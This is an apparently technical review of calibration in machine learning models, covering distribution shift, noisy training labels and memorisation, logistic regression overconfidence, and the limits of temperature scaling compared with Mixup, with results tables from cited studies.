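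The ImageNet pattern did not hold for medical images. Hekler and colleagues adapted four of the models to breast ultrasound, chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions and retinal scans. On all four datasets, the two convolutional models, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were more accurate and better calibrated than ViT and BEiT, even though BEiT is newer than ResNet. When the researchers corrupted the skin images, ECE rose with the error rate for every model, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. They concluded that the robustness on ImageNet came from the training, especially pretraining on huge numbers of similar images, and that the architecture didn't guarantee it. The datasets range from 780 ultrasound images to more than 109,000 retinal scans, and ECE on the smallest is very uncertain.

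### Satellite images under cloud

A model that starts out well calibrated has no underconfidence to offset the overconfidence that a shift in the data causes. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 image models on satellite and aerial photographs, leaving the models unchanged and training only a simple classifier on each model's features. On clean images, models pretrained on satellite data and models pretrained on everyday photographs both had about 84% accuracy and an ECE of 3 to 4 points.

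The researchers then added artificial clouds. At the third of five severity levels, average accuracy fell to 34%, and almost every model was overconfident. Thick cloud hides the features that distinguish a field from a forest, so confidence should have fallen about as far as accuracy did. On two datasets where all models received the same colour channels, the satellite-pretrained models had an ECE of 44 points, compared with 25 for the others.

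One possible explanation, from Lehmann and colleagues, is that training a model to ignore haze and lighting also makes it ignore the loss of information. The internal features of the satellite-pretrained models changed less when clouds covered the image, and the models' confidence was almost unrelated to how much the features changed. This evidence is correlational, and the clouds were synthetic. Temperature scaling on clean images did not solve the problem. Replacing the simple classifier with a Gaussian process, which averages over many possible classifiers, roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images.

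### Why CLIP gives conflicting results

CLIP learns in pretraining to match images with captions, so it can classify an image without further training by comparing it with the class names. Minderer and colleagues found CLIP well calibrated for a model of its accuracy, but Vishniakov and colleagues found it overconfident.

Vishniakov and colleagues compared a ViT and a ConvNeXt trained as CLIP models with supervised versions of the same two designs, trained on labelled images. On ImageNet, both CLIP models were overconfident and both supervised models were slightly underconfident. On a set of drawings, sculptures and other renderings of the same objects, the CLIP models were more accurate than the supervised ones but still had higher ECE. Architecture cannot account for the difference, since each design appeared in both groups. But the groups differed in both training task and data, so the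 comparison doesn't show which mattered more.

Evidence from CLIP models suggests that calibration depends on the training data. Vishniakov and colleagues used open models trained on LAION, a public collection of web images and captions, whereas Minderer and colleagues used OpenAI's original models. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) confirms that the training data matters. The favourable results came mainly from models trained on OpenAI's own collection, and models trained on 80 million LAION pairs were much worse calibrated than ordinary classifiers. After temperature scaling, however, CLIP models as a group were better calibrated than the others, so much of the error was in the scale of the scores, as with the networks of 2017.

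The BiT experiments seem to contradict this, since more pretraining data made no consistent difference. But developers had fine-tuned every BiT model on ImageNet, so its scores could adjust to that task. CLIP had learned to match images with captions and chose among the 1,000 class names without further training, so any mismatch in scale remained.

### Time series models

Pretrained forecasting models, often called time series foundation models, predict future values of quantities such as sales or blood glucose. They express uncertainty as *quantiles*. 90% of outcomes should fall below the predicted 90% quantile, and 80% should fall in the interval between the 10% and 90% quantiles. A model is overconfident if its intervals are too narrow to contain the expected share of outcomes.

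*Beyond Accuracy* (Adler, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested five pretrained forecasting models on six datasets that most of the models had not seen in training. The average gap between stated and observed quantiles was around 5 points or less on most datasets. The models were not consistently overconfident or underconfident, except on monthly patent counts, where every model was overconfident. ARIMA and N-BEATS, two standard methods fitted to each dataset, were usually underconfident. The pretrained models also did well on artificial series of pure noise, where good forecasts need wide intervals.

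Adler and colleagues attribute the result to the training loss. These models minimise *quantile loss*, which penalises errors above and below a forecast unequally. For the 90% quantile, an outcome above the forecast is penalised nine times as much as one equally far below it, so the average loss is lowest when 90% of outcomes fall below the forecast. They argue that image and text models instead minimise classification or reconstruction error.

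This explanation seems incomplete. Image classifiers usually minimise log loss, which also rewards predicting the true probabilities. When Adler and colleagues replaced the models' quantile outputs with other types, outputs based on flexible probability distributions were calibrated about equally well, while those restricted to a single bell curve were underconfident. The distribution shapes a model can express therefore matter as well.

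*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) is a broader test of 14 models on 55 dataset configurations. Average error differed considerably between models trained with the same kind of loss. Among those trained with quantile loss, it was 5.0 points for TiRex and 7.4 for TimesFM. Among those that divide the range of values into bins and minimise log loss, it was 6.3 for TabPFN-TS, a tabular model applied to forecasting, and about 10 for Chronos-T5. Sundial, which generates whole sample trajectories, was the most overconfident. Its 80% intervals contained only 40% of the outcomes.

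The larger study also shows how an average can hide errors in both directions. Calibration error was 40% higher on average when measured separately for each step into the future than when the steps were pooled. One model looked well calibrated overall on air pollution data, but when it predicted pollution peaks, 27% of the outcomes fell below its 10% quantile because the predicted peaks were too high. A model that isn't systematically overconfident or underconfident may therefore still be unreliable on some kinds of input.

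Long forecasts were more consistently overconfident. Some models can predict only a limited number of steps at once, so to forecast further they feed their own predictions back in as if they were data. Adler and colleagues found that every model that did this was overconfident, and more so when it predicted fewer steps at a time.

### Predicting the direction of the error

A change in the data is the best predictor of whether a model shifts toward overconfidence or underconfidence. In the image experiments, every type of model became more confident relative to its accuracy as conditions got worse. Whether a model ended up overconfident depended on its initial calibration, so ConvNeXt could remain underconfident on images that made a ResNet extremely overconfident.

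Adapting a model to a new task can make it overconfident on some inputs and underconfident on others. *Open-Vocabulary Calibration for Fine-tuned CLIP* (2024) tested seven ways to tune CLIP on 11 datasets. The tuned models tended to be underconfident on the classes in the tuning data and overconfident on new classes. An evaluator who tested only the tuning classes might sharpen the probabilities to correct the underconfidence and so worsen the overconfidence on new classes.

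The subject area matters too, although its effect is hard to separate from other factors. Byun (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, tested models that answer questions about medical images. The models were overconfident across three model families and from 2 billion to 38 billion parameters, and different prompts did not fix this. Medical images are less familiar to these models than web photographs, but the models also generate text, and the later stages of a language model's training can change its confidence.

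Model size and the loss function are much weaker predictors of overconfidence. Training with log loss produced overconfident networks in 2017 and underconfident ones in 2025, when the training methods and data were different.

Good calibration on familiar data is only a limited guide to calibration on other data. Minderer and colleagues found that the families of image models that were best calibrated on ImageNet were also among the best calibrated on changed images. Lehmann and colleagues found almost no relation between how their 16 satellite models ranked on clean images and how they ranked under moderate cloud (rank correlation 0.07). The two results are compatible because the satellite models differed so little on clean images that their ranking there carried little information. Large differences between models may persist when the data change, but a difference of a point or two on a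 clean test set is little help in predicting which model will be overconfident on worse data.

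## Does training on noisy labels make a model too sure or not sure enough?

Training on noisy labels can do either, depending mostly on how closely the model has fitted those labels. A model that has learned the general pattern in its data, but not the individual wrong labels, is usually underconfident on correctly labelled test data. If training continues until the model fits individual labels, including the wrong ones, instead of the general pattern, it becomes overconfident. Researchers call this *memorisation*.

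### How one label moves a score

Developers train a network by gradient descent. They calculate how the loss would change with each weight, move all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeat. For log loss, the slope with respect to the raw score of class k is very simple:

slope = p_k − y_k

Here p_k is the model's probability for class k, and y_k is 1 for the recorded class and 0 for the others. The slope is the predicted probability minus the label, so training raises the recorded class's score as long as its probability is below 1 and lowers the other scores as long as their probabilities are above 0. Softmax never outputs exactly 0 or 1 for finite scores, so the slope never reaches zero and training keeps moving the scores in the same directions.

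Suppose that an input occurs once in the training data, with label 1, and that training can adjust its scores independently of all other inputs. There are two classes, and the model starts at 50% confidence in each. Each training step widens the gap between the two scores by the slope of the loss. The first step adds 0.5 to the gap, a step at 90% confidence adds 0.1, and a step at 99% adds 0.01. The steps keep shrinking but never reach zero, so confidence keeps rising towards 100%. It reaches 90% after about 10 steps, 99% after about 100 and 99.9% after about 1,000.

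Suppose the same input occurs ten times, seven times with label 1 and three times with label 0. The ten slopes add up to 10p − 7, which is zero at p = 70%, so the score settles there. Exact repeats are rare in real data, but similar inputs can have the same effect, because a model that has to give them similar scores averages over their labels. A network flexible enough to give each training input its own score doesn't have to average.

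### An input that is 70% likely to be class 1

If many inputs each belong to class 1 with probability 0.7 and each has one training label, the labels vary by chance even with no labelling errors. The best classifier predicts class 1 with 70% confidence for every input and is right 70% of the time.

A memorising model instead predicts each input's training label with nearly 100% confidence, so it predicts "class 1" for 70% of the inputs and "class 0" for the rest. A fresh label for the same input matches the memorised one only 58% of the time, the rate at which any two independent labels for such an input agree. The model is therefore overconfident by about 42 points, and it is also less accurate than the classifier that did not fit the individual labels.

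Log loss on the training data does not reveal the overconfidence. At 99% confidence, the memorising model has a training loss of 0.01, compared with 0.61 for the best classifier. Its loss on fresh labels is 1.94, much worse than the 0.69 of a model that always predicts 50%, and it keeps growing as the model becomes more confident.

For other values of η, the memorising model is wrong with probability 2η(1 − η). This is at most twice the error of the best classifier, so memorisation may lower accuracy by only a few points when most inputs are clear. It damages the probabilities more, because the model gives near-certain predictions on ambiguous inputs as well as clear ones.

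### Why the scores keep growing

A network that already classifies its training examples correctly can lower its loss by enlarging its scores, as the networks of 2017 did. If it gets even a few labels wrong, enlarging the scores past some point raises the loss. Take 100 two-class examples, and suppose the gap between the model's two class scores is the same size on every example. If its answers match 99 of the recorded labels, the loss is lowest when the gap corresponds to 99% confidence. If they match 80, the loss is lowest at 80% confidence. If they match all 100, a larger gap always lowers the loss.

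In this simple case, confidence settles at the model's accuracy on the recorded training labels. In real networks, the gap varies between inputs, and weight decay and a limited number of training steps keep the scores finite. Still, this rule of thumb predicts the direction of most of the results below. If 20% of the labels are wrong, a model that fits only the correct ones will be about 80% confident, even if it nearly always gives the correct answer. If it also fits the wrong labels, it will be almost certain, even about the errors it has learned.

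Zhao and colleagues point out that enlarging the scores also brings confidence close to 100% on almost any test input, whether or not the top class is right. They also built a task in which some features are rare, and compared a linear classifier trained on n examples with one trained on 30n. With high probability, both are nearly certain about every possible input, but only the one with more data is always right. When they cut the CIFAR-100 training set from 500 images per class to 50, the network became more overconfident, mostly because its accuracy fell.

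### Memorisation defeats even a perfect noise correction

*Forward correction* is meant to avoid this problem by building the label noise rate into the training loss. The method, studied by Feng, Zhi and colleagues (2026) in *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction*, converts the model's class probabilities into probabilities for the recorded label and then applies log loss to those. With two classes and 20% of labels flipped at random, a model that assigns probability p to class 1 assigns probability 0.2 + 0.6p to a recorded label of 1. With unlimited data, the corrected loss is lowest when p equals the true class probability η, so the model is calibrated against correct labels.

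However, when an example has a single recorded label of 1, the corrected loss is −log(0.2 + 0.6p), which keeps falling until p reaches 1. The correction raises the lowest possible loss from 0 to 0.22 but does not change the value of p that minimizes it.

The argument extends to any number of classes. The probability of the recorded label is an average of noise rates, weighted by the model's class probabilities, so it is largest when all the weight is on the largest rate. Feng and colleagues proved that, as a result, if a model minimises the loss on each training example separately, its confidence goes to 100% everywhere, with or without forward correction. Its expected calibration error then equals one minus its accuracy.

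Under random noise, the corrected and uncorrected models also give essentially the same answers. Under class-dependent noise they can differ, and the correction can do harm. In an example from the proof, labellers record 45% of birds but only 40% of dogs as "dog". Because birds get that label at a slightly higher rate, the memorising model with forward correction answers "bird" with full confidence for everything recorded as "dog", even where the label was right.

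The theorem makes the strong assumption that the training set contains every possible input, each with exactly one noisy label. Every test input has therefore already appeared in training, and the model doesn't average over similar inputs. Most real test images are new, so the theorem describes a limit that networks may approach but won't necessarily reach.

The theorem also uses a lenient definition of accuracy, counting a memorised label as right if it matches the correct label before noise was added. For the 70% input with 20% random flips, this gives an accuracy of 80%. A freshly drawn correct label would match the memorised one only 55% of the time, so the overconfidence on ambiguous inputs is larger than the theorem's accuracy suggests.

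Experiments support this picture. Feng and colleagues trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 800 *epochs*, or passes through the training data, and gave the noise correction the exact flip probabilities. With the correction, test accuracy rose early in training and then fell to match the uncorrected network's. When they trained only a linear classifier on the fixed features of a pretrained network, which leaves much less room for memorisation, the correction clearly reduced calibration error. Giving each image up to ten noisy labels instead of one also steadily improved the accuracy of noise correction, as expected if repeated labels limit the scores.

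They also proved that a noisy label always carries less information than a correct one, except in trivial cases. When two classes are equally common and 20% of labels are flipped at random, the recorded label carries only about 0.28 bits of information about the correct label, compared with 1 bit without noise. Noise therefore acts partly like having less data, and too little data can cause overconfidence even in a model much too simple to memorise its labels.

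### Overconfidence without memorisation

The clearest case is logistic regression, which multiplies each input feature by a weight, adds the results and turns the sum into a probability with the S-shaped curve from the bell-curve example. In *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) analysed it under conditions that should be ideal for it, where the features follow independent bell curves, the labels come from a logistic model, and there are many more examples (n) than weights (d). They proved that when n and d are both large, the fitted model is still overconfident at every stated probability between 50% and 100%.

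The size of the gap is roughly C · d/n when d/n is small. The constant C depends on the stated probability and on the strength of the signal, meaning how widely the true scores vary. For true scores with a standard deviation of 1, their formulas give these gaps:

| Stated probability | C | Overconfidence with 100 examples per weight |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.3 | 1.3 points |
| 80% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 1.3 | 1.3 |
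| 99% | 0.3 | 0.3 |

With 20 examples per weight, the gaps between confidence and accuracy are about five times as large, so answers given with 90% confidence are right only about 84% of the time. The gap at 90% confidence is even larger when a weaker signal makes the classes overlap more.

Two errors in the fitted weights produce the gap. With 20 examples per weight, the fitted weight vector is roughly 15% too long and points about 25 degrees away from the true direction. The extra length makes all the scores too large. The wrong direction makes each score partly reflect features that don't matter, so a high score is weaker evidence than it appears.

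If the number of weights stays fixed while the data grow, random estimation errors are about equally likely to make the model overconfident or underconfident. But when there are many weights, the errors don't cancel out. They add to the length of the weight vector whether the individual weights are too high or too low, which consistently biases the model towards overconfidence.

In simulations with 100 weights, the measured gaps closely followed the theory, even with only four examples per weight. Bai and colleagues also fitted a logistic model to 25,000 CIFAR-10 photographs from five classes and replaced the labels with random draws from that model. A new logistic regression had exactly the right form for these labels, but it was overconfident, and more so than on the original labels.

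The result is limited to logistic regression without a penalty on large weights, and adding such a penalty usually reduces the gap. Models of this kind also need not be overconfident. Bai and colleagues replaced the S-shaped curve with a specially designed one and obtained a model that was slightly underconfident, though in simulations this happened only at stated probabilities between 50% and 51%.

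With still fewer examples per weight, a linear classifier may separate the training classes perfectly even though the classes overlap. Perfect separation is likely even with completely random labels if there are fewer than two examples per weight. When this happens, the weights of an unpenalised logistic regression grow without limit, and its predicted probabilities approach 0 on one side of the boundary and 1 on the other.

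Lyu, Zhou and Zhong (2025), in *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification*, worked out what happens to the scores in this situation for the classifier with the widest possible margin between the training classes. Logistic regression approaches the direction of this classifier on separable data. In one simulation, they drew 10,000 examples with 4,000 features from two overlapping bell curves. On new data, the scores of the two classes still overlapped. On the training data, the scores that would have been on the wrong side of the margin had all moved to its edge, so the two classes looked cleanly separated.

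Lyu and colleagues found the same pattern with features from pretrained models. One test used 555 photographs with 512 ResNet features each, and another used 6,377 film reviews with 768 features each from BERT, a pretrained language model. Their theory is therefore relevant to the common practice of fitting a linear classifier on a frozen pretrained model. In their analysis, calibration error falls with more examples per feature and with a stronger signal. In simulations, it also rose as one class became rarer.

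### How noise makes a model underconfident

The effects described so far lead to overconfidence, but wrong training labels also lower the probability that a model should learn to give the correct label. If 30% of the training labels are wrong and all the test labels are correct, the two-input classifier of Zhao and colleagues is always right but only 70% confident.

Zhao and colleagues also found underconfidence in a real network. They corrupted 30% of the CIFAR-100 training labels and tested on the original ones. The network trained on the corrupted labels was underconfident, while the same design trained on the original labels was overconfident. The noisy network reached its best validation accuracy at epoch 61, compared with epoch 172 for the clean one, and training stopped before it had fitted all the labels. They consider this early stopping the main source of the underconfidence, since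 a network that has fitted every label eventually approaches 100% confidence.

Olmin and Lindsten (2022), in *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels*, treat the case without memorisation more generally. They allow any number of classes K and a noise rate ε(x) that varies with the input, as long as the errors fall evenly on the wrong classes. The probability that the recorded label is class k is then

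η̃_k(x) = (1 − ε(x) · K/(K − 1)) · η_k(x) + ε(x)/(K − 1)

This moves every class probability towards 1/K. With ten classes and 40% noise, a true probability of 70% becomes 43%. Olmin and Lindsten proved that, as with two classes, a model that learns these probabilities still makes the best decisions but is not calibrated against the correct labels. This holds as long as the correct label remains more likely than any single wrong one.

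In a small illustration, they trained a network on two rings of points and stopped training early. With 20% of the labels flipped, accuracy on correct labels was 98.4%, compared with 99.2% without flips, but the probabilities were visibly less certain. Judged by accuracy alone, the noise would have seemed almost harmless.

A model that learns the noisy-label probabilities η̃ loses the most confidence on the clearest inputs. With two classes and 20% random flips, it is underconfident by 20 points where the answer is certain, by 8 points where the likelier class has a 70% chance, and not at all where the classes are equally likely. A model that memorises the noisy labels makes its largest confidence errors on ambiguous inputs.

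A single network can also err in both directions. When Zhao and colleagues added more noise to some CIFAR classes than to others, the network tended to be underconfident on the noisier classes and overconfident on the cleaner ones.

### From underconfidence to overconfidence during training

The same network can be underconfident at one stage of training and overconfident at another. In Olmin and Lindsten's account, the model first approaches the probabilities of the recorded labels, then moves away from them as it starts to fit individual examples. This agrees with the usual finding that large networks learn general patterns before they fit wrong labels. It also fits how gradient descent works, since thousands of correct labels for similar inputs push the weights in roughly the same direction, while random errors push them in different directions.

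A network doesn't have to be very large to memorise wrong labels. Olmin and Lindsten trained a network with a single hidden layer of 500 units on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, after corrupting 30% or 50% of the labels. Within 500 epochs it fitted nearly all the training labels, including the wrong ones, while its accuracy on correctly labelled test images fell.

Confidence changes in a similar way in deeper image networks. Before these networks begin to fit the wrong labels, their confidence is far below their accuracy on correct labels, and more noise widens the gap. As they memorise the wrong labels, their confidence rises and their accuracy falls.

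As a model memorises wrong labels, its confidence can overtake its accuracy. Suppose the classes are perfectly distinct, 20% of the training labels are flipped, and the model has memorised a share m of the wrong ones. By the rule of thumb, its average confidence equals its accuracy on the recorded training labels, which is 0.8 + 0.2m. Under Feng and colleagues' assumption that every test input was also a training input, its accuracy measured against the correct labels is 1 − 0.2m. As m rises from 0 to 1, the model goes from 20 points underconfident to 20 points overconfident. At m = ½, confidence and accuracy are both 90%, so average confidence looks perfect even though the model has already lost 10 points of accuracy. Memorised errors reduce accuracy less on new inputs, so confidence would overtake accuracy later there, or not at all.

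The stopping point therefore matters. Stopping when validation accuracy peaks will often leave a model underconfident on correct labels, as it did in the CIFAR-100 experiment. Training longer can bring average confidence closer to accuracy, but only because accuracy falls.

### An encoder trained on deliberately wrong labels

Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, measured whether noisy training labels make a current pretrained language model too sure or not sure enough. Their model, Laya, has about 395 million parameters. It takes a message and a question with fixed options, such as which department should handle a support ticket, and gives each option a probability. They trained it for four epochs on 2,818 examples written by a large language model and tested it on 1,065 others from the same source. They replaced some of the training labels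 with wrong ones but left the test labels unchanged.

| Wrong training labels | Accuracy | Average confidence | Confidence minus accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | 93.5% | +6.6 points | 7.0 points |
| 10%, random | 86.7% | 82.1% | −4.6 | 6.4 |
| 20%, random | 83.5% | 71.2% | −12.3 | 13.1 |
| 40%, random | 78.1% | 53.8% | −24.3 | 24.4 |
| 20%, to the most easily confused option | 79.4% | 72.2% | −7.2 | 8.9 |

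The model went from overconfident to underconfident with only 10% label noise. The signed gap showed this change, but accuracy and ECE did not, because both were almost the same as in the clean runs.

The model's confidence fell about as far as expected if it had learned the probabilities of the recorded labels. Olmin and Lindsten's formula, applied to the clean model's average confidence of 93.5%, gives about 84%, 75% and 57% for the three levels of random noise. The measured values were two to four percentage points lower.

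Label errors that always went to the most easily confused option produced a smaller gap between accuracy and confidence than random errors at the same rate. Average confidence was nearly the same in both cases, and the gap was smaller only because the model gave more wrong answers.

The exact numbers warrant caution. Each noisy result comes from a single training run, while the clean result averages four. Laya's training procedure also uses its own calibration-aware loss and then fits temperatures on a held-back tenth of the training data, which contained the same share of wrong labels. Both the training and the temperature fitting would lower confidence, and Khan and Misri did not separate their effects. The messages and labels were also synthetic, so the size of the effects may differ with human labels, although the theory predicts the change of direction.

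The result depends heavily on the choice of test labels. If the test labels had contained the same random noise as the training labels, measured accuracy would have been about 78%, 68% and 49% at the three noise levels, by a rough calculation. The same models would then have looked overconfident by three to five points, not far from the clean model's 6.6. Training on noisy labels seems to have made the models' confidence track their accuracy on noisy labels rather than clean ones, while staying slightly too high.

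The study also has weak evidence of memorisation, this time with clean labels. Khan and Misri trained the model on only 143 examples, for either 4 or 54 epochs. The longer training raised accuracy from 74.3% to 76.2%, a difference that could be chance, but increased ECE from 6.7 to 20.6 points. A model that was certain of every answer would have an ECE equal to its error rate, which was 23.8% after the longer training. The measured ECE was close to that, so the model was probably close to certain about almost everything. With 564 examples, training for 20 epochs instead of 4 raised ECE less, from 5.3 to 13.1 points.

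### Noise in training, in testing or in both

Whether the model is overconfident or underconfident therefore depends on where the wrong labels are and whether the model has memorised them. The table below gives the ideal confidence, accuracy and signed gap between them for two classes with 20% of labels flipped at random. A "clear" input certainly belongs to one class, and a "70%" input belongs to the likelier class with probability 0.7. The model without memorisation has learned the probabilities of its training labels exactly. The memorising model has fitted one training label per input with full confidence, and the test labels are fresh draws for the same inputs.

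Real models usually fall between these extremes. The zero gaps also understate overconfidence, because a limited amount of data tends to add some even without memorisation, as it does in logistic regression. When training and test labels come from the same careless source, a zero gap can hide underconfidence, and an evaluator needs at least some trusted labels to detect it.

| Wrong labels in | Clear input, not memorised | Clear input, memorised | 70% input, not memorised | 70% input, memorised |
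|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100%, 100%: 0 | 100%, 100%: 0 | 70%, 70%: 0 | 100%, 58%: +42 |
| Training only | 80%, 100%: −20 | 100%, 80%: +20 | 62%, 70%: −8 | 100%, 55%: +45 |
| Testing only | 100%, 80%: +20 | 100%, 80%: +20 | 70%, 62%: +8 | 100%, 55%: +45 |
| Both | 80%, 80%: 0 | 100%, 68%: +32 | 62%, 62%: 0 | 100%, 53%: +47 |

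## What happens when the inputs barely separate the classes?

When classes overlap, a model that memorises its training labels becomes overconfident even if every label is correct. With two classes, a well-chosen temperature can remove most of this overconfidence. With many classes, a temperature can lower confidence in the top answer but may leave almost no probability for the other likely class.

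### One temperature for many overlapping classes

*On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* (Chidambaram and Ge, 2023) proves a limit on what temperature scaling can repair. In its simplest case, each of k classes is spread evenly over an interval of length 1, and the classes come in pairs. The two intervals in a pair start a distance α apart, so they overlap over a length of 1 − α, and different pairs lie far from each other. An input in the overlap has a 50% chance of belonging to each class of its pair and no chance of belonging to any other.

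The theorem makes two assumptions about the model:

- On every training example, the score of the recorded class is more than log k above all the others, and those other scores lie within a fixed distance of one another.
- Around enough of the training examples, the score of the recorded class hardly changes.

Training examples land at random, so for a pair of classes A and B, on average at least half of the A examples in the shared stretch have no B example very close to them. Around such an example, the correct probability for B is 50%, but the model gives A a high score and B a score about as low as those of the classes that are impossible there. Raising the temperature raises B's probability, but it raises the probabilities of the impossible classes by about as much, so B can't get much above 1/k, its probability under uniform guessing. Lowering the temperature makes B less likely.

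Chidambaram and Ge measure the error as the model's expected log loss minus the lowest loss possible. They prove that this error is at least on the order of (1 − α − 1/k) · log k, even if someone who knows all the true probabilities chooses the temperature. The error of uniform guessing also grows like log k, so they call the temperature-scaled model asymptotically no better than random.

That phrase leaves room for a constant factor. Suppose the two classes of each pair overlap completely and the model gives exactly equal scores to all classes except the recorded one. The best temperature then gives A 50% and divides the other 50% equally among the remaining classes:

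| Number of classes | Lowest possible log loss | Log loss at the best temperature | Log loss of uniform guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 1.79 | 2.30 |
| 100 | 0.69 | 2.99 | 4.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.69 | 4.15 | 6.91 |

At the best temperature, this model is no longer overconfident in the usual sense. It answers A with 50% confidence and is right half the time, so its ECE is zero. But its probabilities for the other classes are wrong. With 100 classes, B gets only 0.5%, so a doctor would learn that the diagnosis is doubtful but not what the alternative is. With two classes there is no error, because B gets the remaining 50%.

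Chidambaram and Ge checked some of the theorem's assumptions by training an image network on CIFAR-10. On the training images, the top score averaged 14.6 and the runner-up 0.4, a much larger gap than the required log 10, or about 2.3. The gap barely changed up to 10 units away from the training images, roughly the smallest distance to an image of another class. These checks don't cover the assumption that all the other scores lie close together. That assumption fails if a photograph labelled "wolf" also raises the score for "husky". A higher temperature will then favour huskies over lorries, and the theorem's limit is less of a problem. This may be common, because pretrained features tend to place similar classes near each other.

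### Training on blended examples

*Mixup* changes the training data instead of the finished model. It picks a random weight λ between 0 and 1 and combines two training examples by adding λ times one input to 1 − λ times the other. It combines their labels in the same proportion, so an image that is 70% cat photograph and 30% dog photograph is labeled 70% cat and 30% dog.

Where the classes overlap, nearly every point lies between examples of A and examples of B. Many different Mixup blends therefore land in about the same place with different label splits. The model minimises its loss by predicting the average of those splits, which gives substantial probability to both classes. Mixup adds these targets between the training examples, where ordinary training has none and a memorised label can therefore dominate the nearby predictions.

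Chidambaram and Ge proved that the error of such a model stays below a constant, however many classes there are and however much they overlap. This bound does not guarantee calibration, because the average label of the blends can differ from the true class probability. When inputs have d > 1 dimensions, the proof also needs a modified method that blends d + 1 nearby examples, because the lines between pairs of examples fill no volume. Chidambaram and Ge conjecture that blending two is enough for real networks.

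### Two bell curves in 300 dimensions

Their first experiment had only two classes, each described by 300 measurements. Every measurement followed a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centred at 0 in one class and at 0.25, 0.05 or 0.01 in the other. The shifts combine across measurements, so the distance between the classes is δ = √300 times the shift, and the best possible accuracy is again Φ(δ/2).

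Chidambaram and Ge drew 4,000 training points, held back a tenth to fit the temperature, and trained a ResNeXt-50 network until it fitted the rest. They compared it with networks that were trained on blends of two or five examples and had no temperature scaling.

| Shift per measurement | Distance δ | Best accuracy | ECE, ordinary training and temperature scaling | ECE, blends of two | ECE, blends of five |
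|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4.33 | 98.5% | 4 points | 12 | 20 |
| 0.05 | 0.87 | 67% | 40 | 15 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 0.17 | 53% | 47 | 19 | 10 |

At the smallest shift, the best possible classifier would be about 53% confident on average. The ordinary network was close to 100% confident in almost all its answers, even after temperature scaling. At the largest shift the order reversed, and Mixup did worse the more examples it blended, probably because the divided labels made it underconfident, as with CutMix.

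### Flipping labels between paired classes

For a test on photographs, Chidambaram and Ge created overlap by assigning each class a partner and changing 25% or 50% of its training labels to the partner's. At 50%, a training image is as likely to carry the partner class's label as its own. They trained the networks from scratch for 200 epochs, without weight decay or other common forms of regularization, and averaged the results of five runs.

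| Dataset | Labels flipped | Log loss before temperature scaling | After | Mixup | Uniform guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 2.21 | 2.01 | 0.82 | 2.30 |
| CIFAR-10 | 25% | 3.53 | 3.21 | 1.31 | 2.30 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50% | 6.57 | 5.95 | 1.77 | 2.30 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0% | 6.02 | 5.50 | 2.46 | 4.61 |
| CIFAR-100 | 25% | 6.97 | 6.38 | 2.98 | 4.61 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50% | 8.78 | 8.02 | 3.54 | 4.61 |
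| House numbers | 0% | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.34 | 2.30 |
| House numbers | 25% | 1.84 | 1.68 | 0.85 | 2.30 |
| House numbers | 50% | 4.61 | 4.18 | 1.50 | 2.30 |

ECE followed a similar pattern. As the flips increased on CIFAR-10, it rose from 23 to 55 points for the temperature-scaled network and from 7 to 18 for Mixup. Better accuracy explains part of Mixup's advantage on the two CIFAR datasets. But on the house numbers, the ordinary network was more accurate than Mixup and still had a much higher log loss.

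### Was the temperature fitted properly?

The last column of the table is log k, the log loss of guessing uniformly among k classes. A very large temperature makes any model's predictions nearly uniform, so a temperature chosen to minimise log loss should never do much worse than log k on fresh data of the same kind. In six of the nine image tests, however, the scaled network did clearly worse. In the bell-curve test at a shift of 0.01, its log loss was 4.30, although a large enough temperature would have brought it to about 0.69.

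The size of the improvement is also suspicious. Temperature scaling lowered the log loss by about 9% in every row, on both easy and hard data. When a model is almost certain of everything, nearly all of its loss comes from wrong answers, and each wrong answer adds a loss about equal to the gap between the scores. Dividing the scores by T therefore divides the loss by about T. A 9% fall corresponds to a temperature of around 1.1, but the bell-curve network would have needed a temperature in the hundreds.

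The small effect more likely comes from a search that stopped too early than from the cause Chidambaram and Ge propose. They write that a temperature large enough to repair ECE would not be optimal for log loss, but in the worst cases the figures for uniform guessing contradict this. Their implementation followed that of Guo and colleagues, who describe the fitting as so simple that even a naive line search solves it. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) compared several common implementations, including the one from Guo and colleagues, and found that the step size of the search sometimes led to a poor temperature. Berta and colleagues search over 1/T instead. Log loss is a convex function of 1/T, so its slope crosses zero only once and repeatedly halving the interval finds the minimum.

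Berta and colleagues prove that a single temperature can remove all of a linear classifier's calibration error when the data come from two equally common bell-curve classes centred on opposite sides of zero. The classifier only has to point at least partly in the right direction. With about 3,600 training points and a shift of 0.05, for example, a simple classifier that compares each input with the two class averages would be right about 64% of the time instead of the ideal 67%. No temperature can recover the three points lost to its wrong direction, but the right one would make it 64% confident on average. If the classes are not equally common or are off-centre, the correction also needs a constant term. *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (2025) shows that with more than two bell-curve classes a single temperature is no longer enough, and the correction needs squares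 and products of the scores.

The bell-curve experiment is therefore poor evidence for the theorem. It has only two classes, a case where the theorem sets no limit, and its temperature was far from the best one. The comparison with Mixup may even favor the wrong method. At a shift of 0.01, Mixup's log loss was 0.82 with blends of two and 0.74 with blends of five, both worse than the 0.69 from always answering 50%. The image tests have enough classes for the theorem to matter, and Mixup beat uniform guessing in all of them, but these results don't show how much of its lead over temperature scaling would remain if the temperature were fitted properly. None of this affects the proof, or the finding that networks that fit every label are extremely overconfident on overlapping classes before any correction.

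### When noise hides the classes

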